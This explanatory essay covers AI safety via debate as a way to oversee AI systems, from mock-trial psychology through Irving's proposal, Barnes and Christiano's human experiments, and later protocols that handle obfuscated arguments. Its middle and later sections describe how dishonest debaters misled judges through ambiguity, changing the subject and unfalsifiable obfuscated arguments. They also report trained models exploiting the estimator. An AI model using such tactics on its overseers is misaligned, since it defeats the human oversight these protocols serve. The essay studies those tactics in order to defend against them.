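People trust adversarial procedure more than these results justify. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution*, researchers accused 111 male undergraduates of wrongdoing the students knew they had not committed, then tried them under an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure. The students rated the adversarial procedure as fairer and its verdicts as more accurate. In *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, Crombag (2003) reports that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedure, whichever system they are used to. This preference may be a good reason for courts to use the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts are right.

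### Is comparing stories the right standard?

Under Allen and Pardo's theory of *relative plausibility*, the side with the better overall explanation should win a civil case, and a criminal jury should convict only if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and no plausible one in which the defendant is innocent.

People can do what the theory requires. Evidence at a trial doesn't come with Bayes factors, and it is hard to assign them one statement at a time because, as Pennington and Hastie point out, statements depend on each other for their meaning. In *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence*, Allen, Pardo and colleagues (2025) also argue that evidence law aims only for minimal rationality. They reject the common view that it exists to make jurors as rational as possible, partly by protecting them from their own mental limits.

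Critics ask what "plausible" means. If it means "probable", the theory is the same as the probabilistic one and has the same conjunction problem. If it means that a story is coherent, a lawyer can make the story more plausible just by presenting the evidence in a better order, as Pennington and Hastie did, without making it more likely to be true.

Another objection is that the best available story may still be a bad one. In the café example, the owner might prefer the supplier theory to the accusation against Dana when the real cause is that somebody miscounts the till every Friday. Allen and Pardo can reply that jurors are free to think of explanations that neither side offered, which helps if the jurors know enough about tills to think of a miscount.

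The experiments are also a problem for the critics. If a judge's opinion of each piece of evidence drifts towards the leading side, the Bayes factors drift too, and multiplying them, even carefully, compounds the error. A judge could reduce the drift by rating some of the evidence before learning which side it helps, as Holyoak and Simon's students did in their first set of ratings. This is only possible for evidence that makes sense without the rest of the case.

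### From mock trials to long debates

By default, lay judges come closer to judging the overall case than to judging line by line, though their overall view depends partly on presentation and on which side took an early lead. How researchers ask for a verdict can change this. In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that people who gave a single judgment at the end reasoned as the story model predicts, while those who gave one after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running total. Judges who state a probability after every round, as in Michael and colleagues' study, may therefore pay more attention to individual exchanges than a juror would.

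Mock trials are also very short. Holyoak and Simon's students finished in under an hour, including all the ratings, while the COVID-19 judges spent about 100 hours each. A judge with more time has more chances to correct a mistaken first impression, but also sees more evidence that the impression could lead them to misread. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

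The subject matter may be a bigger difference. Jurors can judge a story about a brawl because they know how angry or frightened people behave, but most people don't know how viruses acquire a furin cleavage site. Pennington and Hastie expected experts in other fields to build different kinds of explanation, such as a doctor's causal model of an illness or an engineer's model of a circuit. A lay judge in a technical debate lacks such a model and may have to rely on the debaters to say which explanation is plausible. Who wins the exchanges could then matter more than in a murder trial, because it is one of the few things the judge can assess.

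## The theory of AI debate: letting one disputed line settle the whole

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate for judges who cannot tell which side's account of a technical question fits the evidence. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim that a person can check. Whoever is right about that claim wins the whole debate.

Two copies of an AI system receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each copy for winning. After training, the system can answer questions without debating, since its first answer should be the one that would have won.

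In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins, even though the debaters never compared beaches or prices. If the Alaska debater switches to Hawaii halfway through, they lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

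Unlike students at a tournament, AI debaters choose what to argue and may agree, so neither has to lie. They also need to refute only one argument to win, whereas a policy debater who refutes one of five arguments and ignores the rest has conceded four. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges may find this unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after another argument made alongside it has turned out to be misleading.

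This is a form of line-by-line judging in which the judge rules on only one line and never weighs the whole case. The debaters have to work out which part of the case to dispute.

### A dispute about a long report

Suppose a hospital reports that it spent £84 million last year. The judge can read an invoice but doesn't have time to read all 36,000. Debater A says the total is right and debater B says it is wrong.

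| Level | A's claim | What B disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | The hospital spent £84 million | The total |
| Departments | Ten totals that add up to £84 million | Surgery, at £12 million |
| Months | Twelve totals that add up to £12 million | March, at £1 million |
| Invoices | 300 amounts that add up to £1 million | One invoice, at £18,400 |

The judge checks the additions and sees that the invoice is for £184,000, so B wins. Researchers call the last claim a *leaf*, because they picture the main claim as a tree that branches into sub-claims.

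If the invoice had been for £18,400, A would have won, and the judge would have seen one correct invoice out of 36,000. That is evidence about the total only because B chose the invoice. If the total is wrong, at least one department's total must be wrong, and within it at least one month's total and at least one invoice. An opponent who never makes a mistake will follow the errors down to a wrong invoice, so if such an opponent ends up disputing a correct one, there was no wrong one to find. If the total is right, A can win by giving the true figures at every level, whatever B disputes.

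The leaf is weaker evidence when the opponent is fallible. Suppose B picks a false branch 90% of the time at each of the three levels. B then exposes a false total 73% of the time (0.9³). If an honest A always wins, a win for A is about 3.7 times as likely when the total is correct as when it is false, which is a Bayes factor of 3.7. With twelve levels, B would expose a false total only 28% of the time. If B picked invoices at random and only one was false, a win for A would be almost no evidence that the total was correct.

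### What complexity theory adds

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a computer program that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

The questions this judge can answer alone form the class P. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if an adviser names the 300 people, the judge has to check only 44,850 friendships.

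The adviser cannot prove in the same way that no group of 301 exists, but a second debater can help. If A says that 300 is the maximum and a perfect opponent cannot name a larger group, there isn't one.

With more turns, debaters can settle questions that seem to be harder still. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is how many of the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (about 10³⁰) are prime. A gives a count for the whole range and for each half, B disputes one half's count, and they repeat this on the disputed half. After 100 rounds, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

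Mathematicians have not proved that all these classes differ, and whether P equals NP remained an open problem as of December 2026. Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy because they do not expect any trainable system to answer every question in PSPACE. The argument still shows that, in principle, a judge's modest abilities need not limit what debate can settle.

### How much the judge has to read

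The 2018 result left open how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

A judge working alone would have to read every digit in a string of a million 0s and 1s to decide whether it contains an even number of 1s, because changing any digit changes the answer. In a debate, debater A writes down after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and debater B points to a step where A went wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that step. Three more bits give A's answer before the step, the digit, and A's answer after it, so 23 bits are enough. For a calculation with a trillion steps, the same method takes 43 bits.

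Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all of a million digits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits in any form of debate.

Only the judge does less work. A still has to write out a million steps, B has to find the wrong one, and the theorem assumes both have unlimited computing power. Reading a bit is also much easier than assessing a sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little checking.

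The judge can read so little because A has made claims about the intermediate results. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simpler debate in which each side can only reveal true individual facts. On the even-or-odd question, their judge would still give each answer a 50% chance after seeing 999,999 random digits. They suggest that debate depends critically on high-level claims, which commit a debater to something an opponent can later disprove. Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about television channels had no errors for a similar reason, because the first debater rested the whole case on three named days.

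### The digit experiment

Language models were too weak in 2018 to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its inked pixels. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could not misreport a pixel. Both chose pixels by searching through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does.

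| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the judge chose the true digit. In the last column, the honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies, so the gain doesn't come only from giving the judge fewer options.

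Commitment also reduced the advantage of going second. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68% of the time when the liar started and 51% when the honest debater started. With commitment, those figures rose to 87% and 84%. Kovařík and Carey later proposed testing for this kind of gap, since a debate whose result depends heavily on speaking order is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

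The most successful lies included calling a 5 an 8 and calling a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues think these lies worked because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could not show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment tested whether opponents choose more informative evidence than a random selection would provide. It did not test narrowing a dispute to one leaf, because the judge looked at all the revealed pixels together. Another game by Irving and colleagues came closer to the full proposal. Two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal only one pixel to the judge. In one example, the honest player points out a dog's floppy ear, and the liar calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replies that the cat's head would then be where the bricks are. The liar says the ear is sticking out from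 behind the bricks, but gives up when the honest player asks why the bricks have no visible edge there. Honest players usually won, but these were informal games, not a controlled trial.

### What has to go right

The theory depends on near-perfect debaters, and training may not produce them. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both copies of the model learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so a copy that starts lying again wins.

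Unlimited computing power is another unrealistic assumption. B could find the false invoice because B knew every invoice. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the false sub-claim can take far more computation than listing the sub-claims. A liar can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument of many plausible steps in which neither side can find the faulty step.

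The judge also has to be right about the last disputed line. Someone who weighs ten points can misjudge one and still reach the right verdict, but in this kind of debate a mistake about that line reverses the result. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which debater A says that the first error is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one logical step, which the judge may be able to check without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. Judges may also accept a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion.

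Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that nobody can settle by theory whether people are good enough judges. In their view, debate will improve the answers of a judge who can follow an argument and correct a bias once someone points it out, but it may worsen those of a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter a bias, because the debaters will learn to supply them. There may be a threshold of ability between the two, but they call this an intuition, and the threshold could differ from question to question.

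They proposed testing this with people as the two debaters and the judge, without waiting for better AI. The debaters would need practice, since otherwise the honest debater might win only because the other hadn't learned to lie well. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert never noticed, so the researchers let the judge ask questions in the next trial.

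Finally, both debaters have to accept that the sub-claims settle the main claim. Everyone agrees that a hospital's spending is the sum of its departments' totals. But in the café example, the accuser could say the case depends on Dana's false statement about the till, the defender could say it depends on the Fridays when she was away, and neither has to accept the other's breakdown. Irving and colleagues think debate can combine several lines of evidence if one side summarises them and the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

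### Claims that rest on many weak points

AI debate depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check. Claims that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are a good test of the premise, because no single piece matters much.

A judge who sees only each side's best evidence can be misled even if nobody lies. Suppose A has twenty independent points that each favour it by 1.5 to 1, and B has two that each favour it by 10 to 1. All the evidence together favours A by about 33 to 1, but if each side has time for only two points, the judge sees odds of 44 to 1 for B. Kovařík and Carey show that in debates like this each side presents its strongest evidence, and the judge's error comes from what is left out. A would need twelve turns to outweigh B's two points. B could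 make this worse by stalling, which means raising problems that look fatal until A uses a turn to explain each one away.

A could save time by summarising the case as twenty independent points worth 1.5 to 1 each and inviting B to challenge any of them. If each point is really worth only 1.2 to 1, the evidence favours B by 2.6 to 1, so A's conclusion is probably false even though A has exaggerated each point only slightly. A piece of evidence that turns up 60% of the time when A is right is worth 1.5 to 1 if it turns up 40% of the time when A is wrong, and 1.2 to 1 if it turns up 50% of the time. To catch A, the judge would have to tell 40% from 50% for a single point, which few people could do reliably.

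Strict judging can also punish the side that is right. If A has exaggerated one of the twenty points in this way, the odds are still 27 to 1 in A's favour, but B can win by exposing it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They add that people often struggle to judge probabilistic arguments and that only experiments can show whether the proposal would work.

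Chance events cause a similar problem. A debater who predicts how an epidemic will spread can choose a plausible outcome at every step, without lying at any of them, and still reach a very improbable result, because the chance outcomes all lean in the same direction. B might be able to point to a total in which the luck should have averaged out, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a total always exists. Even when it does, the judge has to look at the whole sequence to see the problem.

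Spreading the support over many items does not always protect a liar. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and A says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. One random check catches an error about a quarter of the time, and ten independent checks catch one about 95% of the time, even if B doesn't know which papers A got wrong.

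If A instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single bad paper overturns the claim, and a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Li and colleagues let B win by showing that A's argument is this sensitive to small errors. The drawback is that A also loses when the claim is only narrowly true, but they consider this reasonable for arguments that depend on imprecise human judgments.

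The size of the margin therefore matters more than the number of items, as long as the judge can tell whether each item is true. In the COVID-19 debate, Wilf and Miller narrowed much of their disagreement to one number, the chance that a leaked virus would first surface at the Huanan market, but the judges had no source where they could look it up.

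## When a false case has no flaw anyone can point to

In 2019 and 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI tried out Irving and colleagues' proposal with people in all three roles. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

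*Debate update* describes debates in which two people who understood the physics argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who were good at reasoning and bad at physics, so they accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Barnes and Christiano were looking for a format in which these judges would choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

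Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules and tried again. This was a good way to find weaknesses, but it didn't measure how often an ordinary debater would exploit them.

### How the dishonest debaters escaped

In the first debates, both sides wrote whatever they liked. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand an awkward question, then ask a new one to change the subject. They could also set up the problem in a misleading way and fill in the details with true statements. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right.

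The researchers then structured the debates. Each debater made several claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of those objections. The judge decided the debate based on its last round.

Dishonest debaters responded by being ambiguous. Suppose a liar says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar splits this into two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the first claim, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the honest debater disputes the second, the liar lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct on its own, but together they count 5 twice. The physics debates involved much harder phrases, such as "the displacement due to the iceberg", which might or might not include the air inside the ice.

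The solution was *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which claim the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose a meaning to avoid the attack. If it answers that both ranges include 5, the honest debater can attack the addition. If it leaves 5 out of either range, that range is one prime short. Copying an AI system is easy. For human debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

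Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says so, but the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. They instead scored each outcome by how strongly it favoured one debater's figure over the other's, in effect using a Bayes factor. Each time the event happens, the liar gains a factor of about 1.02. Each time it doesn't, the honest debater gains a factor of 200. After 100 events, of which 98 happen, the honest debater is ahead by about 5,600 to 1, despite having lost 98 of the 100 exchanges.

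### An argument nobody can fault

None of these changes solved the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which of the many steps is wrong.

Two debaters might argue about whether a number is prime when it is several hundred digits long and the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one has factors. Finding them is so hard that encryption systems rely on the difficulty. The liar says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors, up to its square root, into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor, which is true of nine of them.

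The honest debater has to dispute one of them, and has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the false one. The liar then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges. After three rounds, the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having chosen the false claim every time, and the ranges are still far too long to search. One wrong guess is enough to lose, because every claim the liar makes from then on is true. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and can explain why, but will almost certainly lose every exchange after the first wrong guess.

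Barnes and Christiano, who give a simpler version of this example, doubt that it would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. The judge would then expect the honest debater to find a mistake in a bad proof about the test, but not in a bad claim about a range of factors. With the physics arguments, judges had no similar way to tell which mistakes the honest debater should be able to find.

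Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a liar can build an obfuscated argument without a famous hard problem. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks any statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A then F". Because F is false, "if A then F" is false exactly when A is true. One of the two assertions is therefore false and the other true, but nobody can say which is which without settling A. The liar can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

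Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half finished. A single mistake could have undermined the whole argument. An opponent could say of either, "There must be an error here, but I can't tell you where," which is also all that an honest debater can say about an obfuscated argument.

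Checking one step doesn't help the judge much. Suppose an argument has 25 steps, and exactly one is wrong. An honest debater who doesn't know which one can only give each step a 96% chance of being right, while the liar says 100%. In Barnes and Christiano's two honest arguments, the widest disagreement about a final step was also about 4 percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge.

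Barnes argued both sides of one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used an argument from Bernoulli's principle. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. The honest side had a simpler and more convincing argument, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion. A judge who compared the two arguments as wholes might well have chosen correctly, but the researchers didn't want to rely on this because they thought judging small claims was more likely to keep working on subjects the judge does not understand.

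Wilf also said that he had lost most of the exchanges in the COVID-19 debate but was right anyway. Obfuscated arguments show that this can happen even when the exchanges are fair. But someone who is wrong can say the same thing, so a judge learns little from it.

It isn't clear how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. But Barnes said they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and a better physicist might have found them. In a discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

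Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a false one. This requires the argument to be either fairly short or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. Later proposals are meant to restrict debaters to arguments like these.

### Writing the whole argument out

The first of these proposals excludes arguments that are too long to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The even-or-odd debate in the previous section worked the same way, but here a step can also depend on human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair.

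This prevents the trick with the factors. To claim that a range contains no factor, Alice would have to write out the argument in steps that a person could check. For this claim, that means testing the candidates one by one, and there are too many for any computer to finish.

Under the guarantee, an honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and needs only slightly more computation than the work itself takes. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

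Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks human raters whether the flaw is there. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

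This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the individual judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by 1 percentage point, the conclusion's probability may shift by at most some number K of points. K is large if, for example, leaving out a single study would reverse the result of the whole review. The number of ratings grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps.

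The number of ratings can be enormous even if it doesn't grow. Even when K is 1, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million ratings, because the judge has to measure the raters' agreement to within about a sixth of a percentage point. Proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

The larger drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could explore a small part of an argument far too long for anyone to write. Under the new rules, a programmer defending a large piece of software would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In slides about the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as a problem for the future, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

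### Putting a probability on every step

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, again lets the debaters explore only part of a long argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the sub-claim she picked until they reach a claim a person can judge.

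To see why this helps, suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. He also says that the main claim is false, which is consistent because he knows that one of the ten is false.

Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. Her best guess is to pick a sub-claim at random and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true, and she earns the difference between 100% and 90%, or 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9 points. On average she earns

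0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

In the earlier debates, Bob lost if he couldn't find the false step. Here, Alice can make a profit only if she knows more than Bob, which she doesn't when the argument is obfuscated.

Bob could try to cheat by giving a false probability for the main claim and sensible ones for the sub-claims. So each round tests whether his new probabilities are consistent with the one he gave for the claim they are meant to support. Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of any inconsistency. The points at stake increase each round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob gains more than she could have lost in earlier rounds.

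Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) revised the theory in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. They prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can always get an average reward of at least a certain amount. They also prove that for any dishonest strategy she uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward below that amount and doesn't need much more computation than hers.

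"Not much more" depends on how finely Alice divides her claims. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of sub-claims. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about a billion billion for twenty, so the theory covers only arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it, because each correction used to build the strategy requires knowing the true answers. The hope is that training will find something close to it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested this by training copies of a small language model on questions about long texts. The debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale doesn't fully explain this result, but they tested only one model, with a billion parameters,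 for at most 100 rounds of training, so scale could still be the whole explanation.

The protocol also requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of sub-claims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that if Bob thinks each sub-claim is 90% likely, he should think the main claim is, say, 95% likely. An argument that needs only a majority of several independent sub-claims to be true can meet this condition. A chain of ten independent steps fails it, because if each step is 90% likely, the whole chain is only 35% likely.

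So Alice can lose with a true claim if her only argument for it is a long chain. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. She added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano first used to describe the problem. Irving agreed that the work should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. The protocol keeps debaters from gaining by lying, but partly by rejecting honest arguments that look the same as dishonest ones.

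Barnes also suggested, more hopefully, that the honest debaters in her experiments may have chosen the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have used several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain of reasoning.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. If only she knows where the flaw is, she can steer the debate in ways he can't defend against. Irving proposes using two similar models, such as copies of the same one, and letting Bob see either Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from. He accepts that this would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

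### Turning away fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. In this protocol, described in the previous section, Bob spot-checks Alice's claim that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. He can rely on a few random checks if she says that 66 papers do, but if she says that exactly 50 do, he can reject her argument as too sensitive.

To apply this to other kinds of argument, Li and colleagues need a way to measure sensitivity. They start with *sensitive blocks*, which are sets of sub-claims that would reverse the verdict if Alice's answers to all of them changed. When she says that 66 papers support the claim, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, because removing them leaves 49.

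Bob now gives each sub-claim a weight, making the total as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block still add up to at least 1. That smallest total is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, written ρ (rho). In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get 0, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about must form a sensitive block, since correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of her errors, even if he doesn't know where they are.

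| Papers Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Minimum chance that one check finds an error, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The debate starts with an agreed limit on ρ, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds it. With a limit of 10, she could defend the claim with 55 papers but not with 50, even if all 50 were sound. For a claim that needs all its sub-claims to be true, ρ is the number of sub-claims. Alice would therefore lose with a 1,000-step proof unless she could organise it differently.

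If no person can judge the sub-claim that Bob picks, Alice breaks it down further, and Bob picks again. Over d levels, his chance of ending up at a false claim is at least 1 in ρ^d. Suppose that every claim splits into 99 parts, ρ is 4, and there are three levels. Bob then catches a lie at least once in 64 debates on average, and about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. Checking every claim at the third level would mean judging 970,299 claims. Each extra level makes Bob's search four times longer.

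Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. If every possible way of breaking down the claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of its d levels, a checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d answers to be right 95% of the time. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 58 answers. This limit counts Bob's own predictions of what people would say as well as the judge's answers, and it applies even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument.

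The new protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate because Bob has at least the stated chance of catching Alice in a lie on every question. Prover-estimator debate works on average over a range of questions, so Alice could still get away with lying about a small share of them, and these might be the ones that matter most. In the new protocol, each debater's best strategy is also to be honest, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. Splitting a claim into many parts also has a much smaller downside in the new protocol, so 99 papers are no longer a problem.

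Bob argues very little in this version. He measures how sensitive Alice's argument is and then picks a line at random, as an auditor might. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opponent altogether. One AI system does a long calculation that relies on many human judgments, and the judge spot-checks a few of them. This works if the result would stay the same even with a small fraction of the judgments wrong. If that fraction is 5%, the number of checks is on the order of 20, times some further factors.

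Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method works for every calculation. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all. They argue that such a result isn't worth much anyway, because human judgments are often wrong. They suggest making results more reliable by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that most people make.

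### When one line can stand for the whole case

Line-by-line judging can therefore work even if the judge sees only one line, as long as a false verdict would need errors in a large share of the lines that support it. It fails when a few errors anywhere in a long list would be enough.

The lines to check have to be chosen by how much depends on them. In the ten-point debate described earlier, one side lost eight points but led because of two strong ones, and it would have fallen behind if either had failed. The sensitivity of its case is only 2. Bob would check one of the two strong points and have at least a 50% chance of finding an error if the verdict was wrong. A judge who picked one of the ten points at random would find a single bad one only 10% of the time.

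This also gives a judge a way to respond to a debater who insists that the other side's case is wrong somewhere. The judge can ask how many steps would have to be wrong for the case to fail. If a quarter of them would, the debater should be able to find a wrong one by checking a few. If one wrong step in a thousand would be enough, failing to find it shows very little, and the judge should be wary of relying on the case at all.

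### Who chooses the rule?

All these calculations need an aggregation rule. Li and colleagues assume a simple one that "all parties agree on" before the debate begins, such as a majority vote of the papers.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that 66 papers support the claim and 33 do not. Bob points out that nine of the 33 are large trials and says each should count as much as ten ordinary papers, which would make the count 66 in favour and 114 against (24 ordinary papers plus nine trials worth ten each). Alice described every paper correctly, so Bob will never find an error, however many papers he checks. Under the agreed rule, she wins, and her argument even passes the sensitivity test.

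Many real disputes are like this. In the COVID-19 debate, both sides accepted that many early patients had links to the market, but disagreed about whether this favoured natural spillover by a factor of 3 or 10,000.

One solution is to make the rule part of the debate. To do this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer is better, given all the claims in that round. A debater who accepts each of the opponent's claims can then challenge the step from those claims to the conclusion. In a version of debate from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, Alice proposes her own plan for answering a question and has to justify each part of it. Bob could then object to the plan itself, for example because it gives a large trial and a small one equal weight.

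The mathematics can account for this. Suppose Alice lists "each paper should count equally" as a hundredth sub-claim, and her argument fails if that sub-claim is false. The sub-claim then gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob would pick it about a fifth of the time.

The difficulty comes when someone has to decide how many ordinary papers a large trial is worth. The debaters can break this into smaller questions, about sample sizes or how often small studies turn out to be wrong, but they need another rule to combine the answers. At some point the judge has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and no document can settle that. The debate can still succeed if judges are usually right about such questions, but if they share a bias, such as being too impressed by a large number of studies, Alice will learn to exploit it through her choice of rule.

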